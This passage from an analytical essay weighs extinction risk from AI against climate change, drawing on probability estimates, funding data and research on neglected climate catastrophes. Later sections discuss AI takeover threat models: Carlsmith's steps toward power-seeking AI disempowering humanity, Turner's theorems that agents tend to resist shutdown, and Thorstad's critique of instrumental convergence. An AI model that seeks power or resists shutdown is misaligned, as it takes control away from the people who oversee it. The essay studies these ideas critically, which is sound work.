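| 83 million (4.1°C by 2100) | 1 percent |
| 300 million (the highest estimate from the same model) | 3.7 percent |
| 1 billion | 12 percent |

The last row uses Parncutt's *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming* (2019), which predicted roughly a billion premature deaths from 2°C of warming. The deaths would be spread over one to two centuries, so many would come after 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) rejects a similar projection of a billion deaths by 2100 because its methods look ad hoc.

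UNEP's 2.8°C lies between Bressler's two scenarios, nearer the cooler one. On these figures, an AI risk of 1 percent is enough to rank AI above climate change, but 0.1 percent probably is not. The 4 percent from Halstead's survey is easily enough. James Fodor's 0.05 percent is too low, since it amounts to only about 4 million expected deaths even if all of that risk is extinction risk.

The thresholds could be too low, because Bressler counted only deaths related to temperature, leaving out floods, crop failures and civil unrest. *Global health 2050*, a report on premature death, says researchers struggle to fill the gap because tipping points, war and mass migration have few historical precedents from which to estimate a death toll. If these causes tripled the 83 million, the break-even risk would rise to 3 percent. The thresholds could also be too high. Warming prevents deaths from cold,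 and in Bressler's low estimate extra emissions save lives on balance. The calculation also leaves out AI disasters that would kill many people but not everyone, and including them would lower the threshold.

### Adding future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. What We Owe The Future's *Supplementary Materials* include an estimate that at least 100 trillion more people can be expected to live if humanity stays on Earth. A more speculative estimate that allows for other possibilities is about 10³⁰ people.

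Counting these lives transforms the climate side of the comparison as well. If Ord is right that climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity's future, the expected loss is

0.001 × 100 trillion = 100 billion lives.

Bressler's 83 million deaths are less than a thousandth of that. On this way of counting, adding them hardly changes the result, even though they are the deaths critics care about most. The ranking therefore depends on which hazard is more likely to destroy the future. AI comes first if its probability of doing so is above 1 in 1,000, whether the future holds 100 trillion people or 10³⁰, because that number multiplies both sides.

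Many people refuse to take that step. A common objection is that preventing someone's birth harms nobody, because no person exists to suffer the loss. On this view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the trillions who would never be born don't make it worse. Schliesser recommends the philosopher Kieran Setiya for objections to MacAskill's axiology, the theory of what makes one outcome better than another. Others grant that future people count but doubt that anyone can predict what would help them, a position that 80,000 Hours considers reasonable.

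Halstead accepts the step but says his ranking does not need it, because AI, engineered diseases and nuclear war would still rank above climate change for someone who cares only about people now alive. The break-even calculation supports this for AI if its risk is about 4 percent and Bressler's figures are roughly right. That result would not hold with Fodor's estimate or Parncutt's figure of a billion deaths.

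### Does the argument say anything about AI?

The Bayesian argument concerns only climate change. Under it, floods and heat deaths don't raise the estimated risk from climate change much, and the research on sensitivity and emissions lowers that estimate, but neither makes an AI catastrophe more likely. A reader who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1 in 100,000 can accept the whole argument and still rank climate change first.

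Critics can also apply the same rule to AI. Mistakes and accidents with present systems are to be expected whether or not later systems could escape human control, so most of them should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Defenders who reject heat deaths as evidence of extinction risk from climate change therefore can't count every chatbot scandal as evidence of extinction risk from AI.

Halstead's case for AI rests on the 2017 survey and on forecasts of when AI will surpass people at all relevant tasks, which users of the forecasting site Metaculus then expected in 2042. He concludes that the danger is not speculative and complains that many people dismiss it as science fiction without engaging with the arguments. But a survey shows what researchers believe, and a date for advanced AI does not show that people would lose control of it. The distinction between harm and extinction rebuts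 a bad argument for ranking climate change first, but ranking AI first requires evidence about AI.

### Is extinction the only thing that counts?

Critics such as McCormick object to the test itself, which gives a hazard priority only if it threatens the whole species. They argue that a disaster that kills 83 million people then ranks below a small chance of one that kills everybody, and the 83 million deaths count for almost nothing. This is a fair description of the arithmetic if future generations are counted.

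The defenders reply that extinction is not their only test. In its 2024 update, 80,000 Hours moved factory farming into its list of the world's most pressing problems, roughly level with nuclear weapons, because of animal suffering, though nobody expects it to end humanity. It also placed climate change alongside global health and compared its toll with those of other causes of death. The World Health Organization has projected 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050. Tuberculosis killed about 1.28 million people in 2022, and outdoor air pollution killed an estimated 4.72 million in 2021. Someone who cares most about large and certain harms may therefore have good reason to work on tuberculosis before either AI or the climate.

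That is a fair reply to anyone who asks only about deaths. It is less convincing as an explanation of the group's ranking. 80,000 Hours says it focuses heavily on existential risks, and it ranks AI above factory farming partly because AI is much more likely to cause an existential catastrophe. The group had also hardly studied disasters that fall between a billion deaths and extinction. In its older guide to climate change, it admits to having thought less about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, though it guesses that warming is very unlikely to cause one. Neither that guide nor the 2024 update gives extra weight to the injustice that the countries warming hurts most did least to cause it.

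### Large harms and the next dollar

The remaining practical worry is that if influential people say climate change comes second, governments and donors may feel excused from dealing with harm that is certain to occur.

Halstead and 80,000 Hours say they want more money spent on climate change, and Halstead helped set up a fund for it. Their advice is about where the next dollar or the next career should go, given what everyone else is already doing. Global spending on climate change rose from about $640 billion a year in 2019–20 to $1.265 trillion in the latest estimate that 80,000 Hours had in 2024. The group's older guide put spending on reducing risks from AI at between $10 million and $50 million a year, which is now well out of date.

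Early money usually pays for the easiest improvements, so later money achieves less. As a simple model, suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a problem brings the same amount of progress. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

importance of the problem / money already spent on it.

If spending on AI risk were now $5 billion, a hundred times the top of the old range, and the two problems were equally important, the next dollar would do about 250 times as much good in AI risk as in climate work. This result depends heavily on what counts as spending. Much of the $1.265 trillion in climate spending is investment in assets such as power plants, which investors expect to pay for themselves. Counting only what philanthropists give to climate work, roughly $10 billion a year by Halstead's figure, reduces the advantage from 250 times to twice.

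Climate work has an advantage that this model leaves out. People can measure emissions and tell whether a policy is reducing them. German subsidies for solar power, for example, helped cut the cost of panels by 92 percent between 2000 and 2020. AI safety has no equivalent measure of success. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this advantage but judges that it does not outweigh the differences in neglect and scale.

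Neglect is a reason to send the next dollar to AI, but it does not make an AI catastrophe any more likely. Neglect can also end. When Halstead wrote, he asked readers to imagine a world in which only a few hundred people thought climate change important, and said that other catastrophic risks were in an even worse position. By the autumn of 2026, AI was leading the news. 80,000 Hours moved climate change down its list partly because climate funding had grown, and by the same reasoning AI should lose some priority as it receives more money and attention. A government setting its whole budget also faces a different decision from a donor with one more dollar, and 80,000 Hours itself notes that the IPCC has called for three to six times the present funding for climate change.

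## The view that climate's worst cases have been neglected

Defenders of the ranking give climate change a low chance of ending humanity partly because nobody has found a way for it to do so. Another group of researchers replies that hardly anybody has looked for one. In the PNAS article *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) ask whether warming could make societies collapse worldwide or even drive humans extinct, and call the question "dangerously underexplored". Luke Kemp, who also wrote the critique of the field with Cremer, had ten co-authors, including the climate scientists Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton. They do not estimate the probability of extinction or compare climate change with AI. They complain that nobody has done the research a good estimate would need.

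### What scientists have not studied

The main gap is in research on warming of 3°C or more. The IPCC has noted that few studies quantify the total global damage at that level of warming. A review of 2,143 health papers on climate change found that only 189, or 9 percent, had a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine, migration and conflict.

Kemp and colleagues offer several explanations for this neglect. The Paris Agreement drew attention to warming of 1.5°C and 2°C. Studies of how one disaster sets off another are hard to do. Climate scientists also tend to "err on the side of least drama" to avoid seeming alarmist, and the IPCC's need for consensus can strengthen that habit.

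There is some evidence against the last explanation. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the six IPCC assessments and ten American and British news outlets. They found that the IPCC's summaries lean towards the severe end of its technical findings, while staying within the accepted ranges, and that the press leans further in that direction. The summaries therefore do not play down the technical findings, but this method cannot detect a subject that the technical chapters never covered.

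Kemp and colleagues also found the vocabulary too loose for research, and proposed definitions:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | Warming of 3°C or more above pre-industrial levels by 2100 |
| Global decimation risk | The chance of losing at least 10 percent of the world's population, with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within a given period |
| Global catastrophic risk | The same, with a loss of 25 percent |
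| Societal collapse | Political fragmentation or state failure, with a fairly rapid, lasting and large loss of capital and identity |
| Extinction threat | A plausible and significant contributor to the total risk of extinction |
| Latent risk | A risk that is dormant under some conditions and active under others |

Twenty-five percent of today's population is just over 2 billion people. Kemp and colleagues admit these thresholds are partly arbitrary. They avoid the term "existential risk" because people have not agreed on what humanity's long-term potential is, so their claims can't be compared directly with Ord's table.

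The Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist* criticizes scientists and campaigners for lowering the threshold for catastrophe from 5°C to 3°C when estimates of the worst likely warming fell. Kemp and colleagues chose 3°C because it is well above the international targets, because the IPCC rates all its main categories of concern as high or very high risk between 2°C and 3°C, and because self-amplifying changes become more likely and the effects much less certain. These are good reasons to study 3°C of warming, but they don't establish that it would kill a quarter of humanity.

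The research they propose has four parts:

1. How the climate would behave in extreme states over the long term, including changes that nobody could reverse, such as the loss of ice sheets.
2. How climate change could cause death and illness on a mass scale.
3. How fragile societies are, and how one crisis could set off others.
4. How to combine these findings with other dangers, such as new weapons, in an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

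They also want the IPCC to write a special report on catastrophic climate change. None of the fourteen special reports it had published by then was on that subject.

### How often the IPCC mentions high temperatures

The most direct evidence of neglect comes from a count of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports. In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, again including Kemp, extracted every temperature written in the form "X°C" from the working-group reports of the fifth assessment and from the special reports up to 2020. They then compared each temperature's share of the mentions with its probability, as given in a 2015 book by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman.

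| Warming | Probability if carbon dioxide reaches 700 parts per million | Share of IPCC mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C or more | About two-thirds | Just over 10 percent |
| 6°C or more | 10 percent | Less than 1 percent |

More than half of the mentions were of 1.5°C.

The size of the gap depends on the carbon dioxide concentration assumed. Jehn and colleagues took 550 parts per million as the level that governments' stated policies would produce. The gap is smaller at that level, and it roughly closes if the count excludes the special report on 1.5°C, which governments had requested. The paper's striking figures therefore assume more carbon dioxide than those policies implied. The probabilities also date from before the IPCC narrowed its range for climate sensitivity.

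*Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, a follow-up study by Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, covered about 11,000 mentions of temperatures in the IPCC's reports from the first assessment to April 2022. The first four assessments covered temperatures above and below 2°C roughly equally. In the sixth, only 14 percent of mentions were of temperatures above 2°C, while 49 percent were of 1.5°C, or 45 percent without the special report.

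The researchers checked what 60 mentions of each temperature referred to. For temperatures up to 4°C, about 70 to 90 percent of the mentions were about global warming. Above 4°C, only 10 to 40 percent were, and the rest were about other things, such as local temperatures. The earlier study had found just three mentions of 8°C in the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts, and one of them was about the temperature that suits salmon. The raw counts therefore overstate how much the IPCC discusses global warming above 4°C.

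But an IPCC author who refers to "the 1.5°C goal" adds to the count of mentions without reporting any research on 1.5°C. When Jehn posted the second paper on an online forum, one reader suggested checking how many mentions of low temperatures appeared near phrases such as "Paris Agreement", and Jehn agreed to look into it. Another reader objected that counting emissions scenarios instead of temperatures would give the opposite result.

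### Are extreme scenarios already over-represented?

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, a letter to PNAS, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) objected that extreme scenarios already get a lot of attention. The highest emissions pathway, RCP 8.5, and its successor account for about half of all scenario mentions in the impact reports of the IPCC's last two assessments. Burgess and colleagues consider both pathways implausible. They agree that scientists should study catastrophes, but fear that more emphasis on extremes would crowd out work on likelier futures.

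Both counts can be right, because IPCC authors usually state policy goals in degrees but often label model results by scenario. A paper on coral reefs under RCP 8.5 deals with about 4°C of warming even if "4°C" never appears in it.

Burgess and colleagues propose a more plausible high pathway, which gives 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100. They cite projections that warming in this range would reduce world GDP in 2100 by about 2 to 15 percent. Even in the most pessimistic standard economic scenario, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then. As a rough illustration, a country whose income doubled and then fell by 15 percent would still be 70 percent richer than today.

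Their view of emissions has held up well. UNEP's latest projection of up to 2.8°C is in the middle of their range, and the IPCC has decided to move away from its most extreme scenario, according to Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. Donald Trump presented that decision as an admission that the projections had been wrong.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues, the *Climate Endgame* group, answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022) that counting scenarios measures which emissions researchers assume, not whether they study catastrophe. The coral paper may use the highest emissions and never consider famine or war. The group conceded that emissions that high look unlikely. But lower emissions could produce the same temperatures if the climate responds more strongly than expected, or the temperatures could arrive later if emissions continue for longer. Cleaner air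 could add to the warming. Actuarial Post's *Actuaries and scientists call for a Planetary Solvency plan* explains that air pollution currently cools the planet by around 0.5°C and that countries are removing it.

The two sides also disagreed about the effects of talking about catastrophe. Burgess and colleagues recalled that fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried that the research could make climate change seem unsolvable and discourage action. Kemp and colleagues replied that studies of nuclear winter had helped the movement for disarmament. These arguments matter for how scientists should speak in public, but they are not evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

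### How moderate warming could lead to catastrophe

Kemp and colleagues' main answer to Burgess is that catastrophe does not require extreme warming. They expect most of the deaths to come from famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by animals such as mosquitoes, with each making the others worse.

Food shortages are one way this could happen. In the four leading maize-growing regions, the yearly chance of production losses above 10 percent rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. If several major harvests fail together, prices jump. Governments may then ban exports to protect their own people, which leaves importing countries with even less. Hungry people protest or leave, weak governments lose control, and fighting disrupts the next harvest.

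Heat adds to the strain in many of the same places. About 30 million people now live where the annual average temperature is above 29°C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. Kemp and colleagues project that around 2 billion people will live in such places by 2070, many of them in states that are already fragile. Burgess and colleagues object that the underlying scenario assumes no climate policy and heavy reliance on coal. However, the scenario reaches only 2.8°C of warming by about 2070, which is UNEP's upper figure for 2100. Slower warming would mostly delay the heat rather than prevent it, though the 2 billion figure also depends on the scenario's high population growth.

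The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. Researchers can model how heat affects maize, but Kemp and colleagues themselves call the link between climate and conflict complicated. They also urge care in drawing lessons from the collapse of ancient societies, because modern trade can bring food to a region whose harvest has failed. The Breakthrough Institute essay notes that deaths per person from climate and weather extremes have fallen at least 25-fold over the past century or so, while the planet warmed. This is good evidence that richer societies cope better with single disasters, but weaker evidence about several harvests failing at once, when the countries that usually send help would also be short of food.

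Mass death would still not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if the survivors could rebuild. Latent risk matters here because a hotter and poorer world might manage in peacetime but be unable to recover from a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

In their reply, Kemp and colleagues illustrate the danger with a calculation. They divide climate risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the effects of warming, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers are independent, the chance of catastrophe somewhere is

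1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percent.

The 99 percent is only an assumption, and the formula counts a failure in any one layer as a catastrophe. Yet in the food example, several things must go wrong, including failed harvests and bad government responses. If catastrophe required failures in at least two layers, the same assumptions would give a risk of about 0.1 percent, and if it required all five, 1 in 10 billion. Kemp and colleagues note that the layers are not independent. If all five always failed together, the risk would be 1 percent however many failures were required. The calculation shows that small risks can add up, but not how large the climate risk is.

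### How far could missing research raise the estimate?

Suppose that warming could end humanity by some unknown route, and let d be the chance that existing research would have found the route if there were one. When researchers find nothing, Bayes's rule gives

new odds = old odds × (1 − d).

A thorough search that finds nothing (d = 0.9) divides the odds by ten, while a poor one (d = 0.1) lowers them by only 10%. So if Kemp and colleagues are right that hardly anyone has looked, the lack of a known route to extinction is weak reassurance.

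But learning that researchers searched poorly for ways climate change could cause a catastrophe can at most restore the odds people gave before the search. Moving from Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change to his 1 in 10 for AI requires the odds to rise 111-fold. A poor search would justify that increase only if Ord had assumed it had a 99 percent chance of success when it really had almost none. He did not assume this, since his estimate already allows for unknown mechanisms. The complaint about missing research therefore counts more against Halstead's 1 in 100,000 than against Ord's figure.

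The 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* supports a similar middle position. The narrower range for climate sensitivity is reassuring, but scientists have not yet ruled out some extreme possibilities.

### The actuaries' estimate of a 50 percent loss

Where research is missing, some analysts use judgement instead. Actuaries do this routinely, because insurers and pension funds must prepare for losses that have never happened. In January 2025, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), a British professional body, and the University of Exeter applied this approach to the whole planet in *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025). The report argues that risk managers should explore the worst plausible outcomes even without firm evidence, and revise their estimates as they learn more.

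Those who say climate's worst cases have been neglected have a good case against the most reassuring economic models. Estimates of the loss from 3°C of warming by 2100 run from 2 percent of world GDP to 44 percent, and some methods give as much as 63 percent. The 2 percent estimate excludes 87 percent of the economy on the assumption that climate change will hardly affect it. Trust and colleagues compare such models to a study of the Titanic's collision that leaves out the possibility of sinking. They recommend starting from the highest estimate and lowering it only when evidence shows it is too high.

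IFoA (2025) warned in a press release that the world economy could lose 50 percent of GDP between 2070 and 2090. Sandy Trust, the lead author, said in the release that the report's method "shows" this loss, but the report takes the figure from an earlier IFoA publication, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*. That publication recommends a reverse stress test, in which an insurer starts with its own bankruptcy and works backwards to the events that could cause it. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it does not show how likely bankruptcy is or when it will happen, so putting a date on a 50 percent loss takes further judgement.

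Readers can mistake the report's categories for forecasts. Its severity scale defines an "extreme" outcome for human life as more than 4 billion deaths, but Trust and colleagues state that the scale is not a prediction. They rate "catastrophic" warming before 2050 as highly likely, meaning a probability of at least 90 percent, but "catastrophic" warming means only 2°C or more. They did not assess deaths because so little research exists.

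One of their economic sources, a paper from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), has since been retracted. They had discussed a projected loss of 15 percent of world GDP by 2050 based on it. Its authors retracted it in December 2025 after two published critiques, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), and told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. The 50 percent figure is older than the paper and so does not depend on it.

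The actuaries' report is also not independent support for *Climate Endgame*. Lenton co-wrote both, Kemp was on the actuaries' advisory group, and the report's severity scale draws on the definitions in *Climate Endgame*.

Critics reject Ord's estimate for AI because it multiplies two guesses about something that has never happened. By that standard they should reject the 50 percent loss too. The actuaries have more evidence, since scientists can measure heat, crop yields and melting ice but not a superintelligent system that does not exist. But getting from those measurements to an economy half its expected size still takes judgement, and even that loss would be far short of extinction. Trust and colleagues defend such judgements by arguing that "a best estimate is better than no estimate at all." Anyone who accepts this for climate change has to let Ord make one for AI.

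The actuaries' standards for acceptable risk can also apply to both AI and climate change. The actuaries note that engineers design nuclear plants to withstand hazards expected about once in 10,000 years, or 1 in 10,000 a year. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI, spread evenly over a century, is roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 for climate change is about 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the limit.

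## The view that neither probability can support a ranking

The actuaries hold that a best estimate is better than none. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree in the case of extinction by AI, because they think the available figures are too unreliable for governments to use. Their objection does not imply that the figures are too high, since an unreliable figure can also be too low. The philosopher David Thorstad, by contrast, is willing to work with probabilities but thinks the usual ones are far too high, for climate change as well as for AI.

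### What would justify a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) ask where the numbers in forecasts of extinction by AI come from, as anyone would before acting on two people's announcement of an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. They know of three good answers. A forecaster can count how often similar things have happened, derive the number from a tested theory, or point to a record of accurate forecasts.

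Car insurers estimate risk by counting from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, which might be all the drivers in one city. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people can build a superintelligent system or would lose control of it.

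Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids by combining counting with theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is the assumption that a machine as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that is right, it helps estimate only when such a machine might arrive, not whether people could control it.

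Track records also fail, because it would take too many forecasts to show which of two forecasters is better at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose both know the true probability of every event they consider. One always reports it. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

Let ε be the floor, here 0.01. The forecasters differ only on a fraction ε of events, and only slightly even there. Over all events, the expected gap between their average scores is about ε² under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, and about ε³ under the Brier score, another. Chance moves the average score of N forecasts by about √(0.1/N). The gap stands out only when this noise is much smaller, so N must be of the order of

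1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts (logarithmic score)

1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts (Brier score).

No forecaster will ever make that many forecasts, so someone with a superb record on elections and wars could greatly exaggerate rare risks without anyone being able to tell.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts are biased upward. People tend to go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons a forecast might be too low, arguing that people who want governments to restrict freedom because of a high estimate must defend it. This is a reasonable rule for making laws, but it is not evidence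 that the risk is small.

### Do the climate estimates pass?

The same test applies to climate change. To estimate its extinction risk, researchers have to estimate future greenhouse gas emissions, the warming they will cause and the damage that warming will do. Tested theory covers the warming well and supports definite forecasts. For example, *Climate change and longtermism*, a summary of Halstead's report, gives 75 centimetres as the most likely sea-level rise this century under current policy.

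Theory is much less help in estimating the damage. Economic models leave out war and mass migration, and *The most important climate change uncertainty* argues that a model cannot estimate the likelihood of something it excludes. This is not a reason to think the risk of collapse is very high. The IPCC does not fill this gap. A reader of the 80,000 Hours climate guide pointed out that the IPCC claims to have dealt with unknown errors only in its estimate of climate sensitivity, not in the wider routes to catastrophe.

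Past cases help little. The Earth has been much warmer, but never with eight billion people who depend on farming and several governments that have nuclear weapons. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the collapse of a global civilisation either.

Climate estimates therefore rest partly on a tested theory, while AI estimates have none of the three supports. That difference is real, but it does not support Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for climate change, which mainly covers mechanisms nobody has thought of. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, neither figure can guide policy, and a critic who uses their essay only against the AI figure applies the standard selectively.

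A reader pointed out another advantage of climate policy in a comment on the essay. Governments need to know how much a policy would change a risk, and with climate change they can compare the policy's outcome with a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of building a good product.

### Thorstad's case that both risks are exaggerated

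Thorstad sets out the opposite kind of scepticism in a long blog series, *Exaggerating the risks*. The series opens with climate change because Thorstad considers it one of the easiest existential risks to study with evidence and thinks Ord's much-quoted estimate is far too high. The posts compare that estimate with Halstead's much lower ones. Thorstad worries about the worst climate outcomes but considers extinction very unlikely even among those. The series then turns to AI and engineered pandemics.

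The method is to collect every argument offered for an estimate and ask whether together they support a number that high. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, applies it to Ord's estimates for pandemics. Thorstad argues that most events have at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of ending humanity, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 needs a strong argument. He finds hardly any argument in Ord's chapter, only familiar facts that sceptical experts also accept.

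The starting point is open to question because Ord's table lists hazards that people picked out for looking dangerous. Most events are harmless, but the average event is a poor guide to these hazards. A reader of the post also objected that if home biology becomes dangerous in 2085, nobody could have had direct evidence of it in 2023. The same difficulty affects AI.

Thorstad's own number for AI comes from a review of a report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the reviewers' answers.

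| Step | Carlsmith | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| People can build sufficiently powerful AI agents | 65% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 20% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 0.1% |
| Some unsafe agents seek power over people, with serious effects | 65% | 30% |
| The problem grows until humanity loses all power | 40% | 0.5% |
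| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad's total is about 1 in 5 million. Most of the gap between this and Carlsmith's total comes from their answers to two questions, how hard safe agents are to build and whether a failure would grow until humanity lost all power. Those two answers alone make Thorstad's total 32,000 times lower. Doubts about the technology don't explain the gap, because Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith that powerful agents would be possible by 2070.

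### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the case against AI risk, building on a working paper from November 2024, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The target is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power because power helps with nearly any goal. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

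1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would be likely to seek power.
3. They would be likely to seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control for good.

The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which the others do not establish. Money is useful for almost everything, and most people want some, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. People have other values that hold them back, and an AI system might too.

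Defenders answer that developers may fail to give AI systems the right values. Thorstad agrees, but notes that misalignment can be minor, as in a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to place far too little weight on avoiding human disempowerment, or enough weight on another goal to override it. The known failures are much smaller and often come from simple programs. In one experiment, a program that was supposed to open chests with keys learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests.

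Thorstad expects language models to do better because they understand what people mean. To check, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, citing the needless harm. This is weak evidence, because it is one conversation with a model that Thorstad calls far from the best, and an answer in a conversation does not show what a more capable system would do when acting alone. Thorstad also observes that a system with the goal of disempowering people would gain nothing by announcing it.

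The paper is stronger on the mathematics. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems that seem to show that most possible agents would resist shutdown. In a simplified case, an agent can either shut down for good or move freely among nine other states, and each of the ten is equally likely to be the one it values most. The chance that it prefers shutdown is therefore only one in ten. Turner's group compared the ways of reshuffling an agent's values among the available states and found that the agent tends to prefer options that keep more states within reach.

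Thorstad has three objections. First, an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to rule anyone. Second, the result depends on how the options are described. If engineers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most agents will enter that network and stay there. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Third, training does not pick values at random. A decent person who meets an old woman at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and adding more crimes to the list does not make that person more likely to commit one.

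These objections show that counting alone cannot predict what values training will produce. Only evidence about trained systems can settle that question. Thorstad also asks whether a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that some would, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough. Showing that the leading arguments fall short also does not establish that the probability is 1 in 5 million.

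### What Thorstad concludes about climate change

Thorstad concludes only that doubts about the AI threat may make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. The case for climate work rests on the harm climate change does to people, since Thorstad thinks that its existential risk is exaggerated too. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad set a high bar for moving money away from charities that can save a life for about $5,000. Thorstad also complained that "AI safety" has come to mean preventing extinction, which makes it harder to fund work on problems such as military AI and data theft.

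Low estimates for both hazards can reverse Ord's ranking. Halstead's upper bound of about 1 in 100,000 for the direct extinction risk from climate change is 50 times Thorstad's figure for AI, although the two estimates cover different periods and Thorstad's also includes catastrophes short of extinction.

### Do decisions need probabilities?

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion and argues that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. A summary of the essay mentions accountability, because people can check who forecasts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, but extinction would leave nobody to check the forecasts of it. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan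 and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, but they accept that unique events can have probabilities and object only to using estimates of extinction risk from AI in policy.

A better reply is that governments cannot avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a rule costs C and would remove a fraction r of the risk of a disaster that costs L. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worth adopting if the probability p of the disaster satisfies

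p > C / (r × L).

With invented figures of $100 billion for the cost, one half for the fraction and $100 trillion for the disaster, the threshold is 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were below that threshold, even if no minister states a probability.

This reply shows less than it may seem to, because the government needs to know only which side of the threshold the risk is on, not whether it is 3 percent or 10. It may also have reasons outside the formula. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a democratic state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Another reader of their essay objected that uncertainty counts against this claim too, since it needs the kind of knowledge they say nobody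 has.

Refusing to use numbers also tends to leave budgets where they are, which favours climate change over AI safety. Jacob Haimes, the host of Into AI Safety, put spending on AI safety in 2024 at roughly $180 million, compared with $1.265 trillion in climate finance. Private investment in AI that year was about $150 billion, so the default also favours building AI over making it safe. Thorstad could reply that people who want to move money from proven programmes should have to justify the change. That rule is defensible, but it still puts some problems ahead of others.

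### How wrong would Ord have to be?

A ranking can be correct even when the estimates behind it are poor. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from climate change, so his ranking is wrong only if his estimates overstate AI's risk relative to climate change's more than 100-fold.

The chance that climate change is really the greater risk depends on the size of the typical error in the estimates, meaning the factor within which about two-thirds of errors fall. The figures below assume that each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, that the errors are independent, and that they follow a bell curve when measured in powers of ten.

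| Typical error in each estimate | Chance that the true order is reversed |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 8% |
| 100 times | 24% |
| 1,000 times | 32% |

Even if the estimates contain very large errors, AI is still more likely than not to rank first. But the calculation assumes that neither estimate is biased, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. An estimate of 10 percent can also be at most ten times too low, since no probability can exceed 100 percent, but it could be a million times too high.

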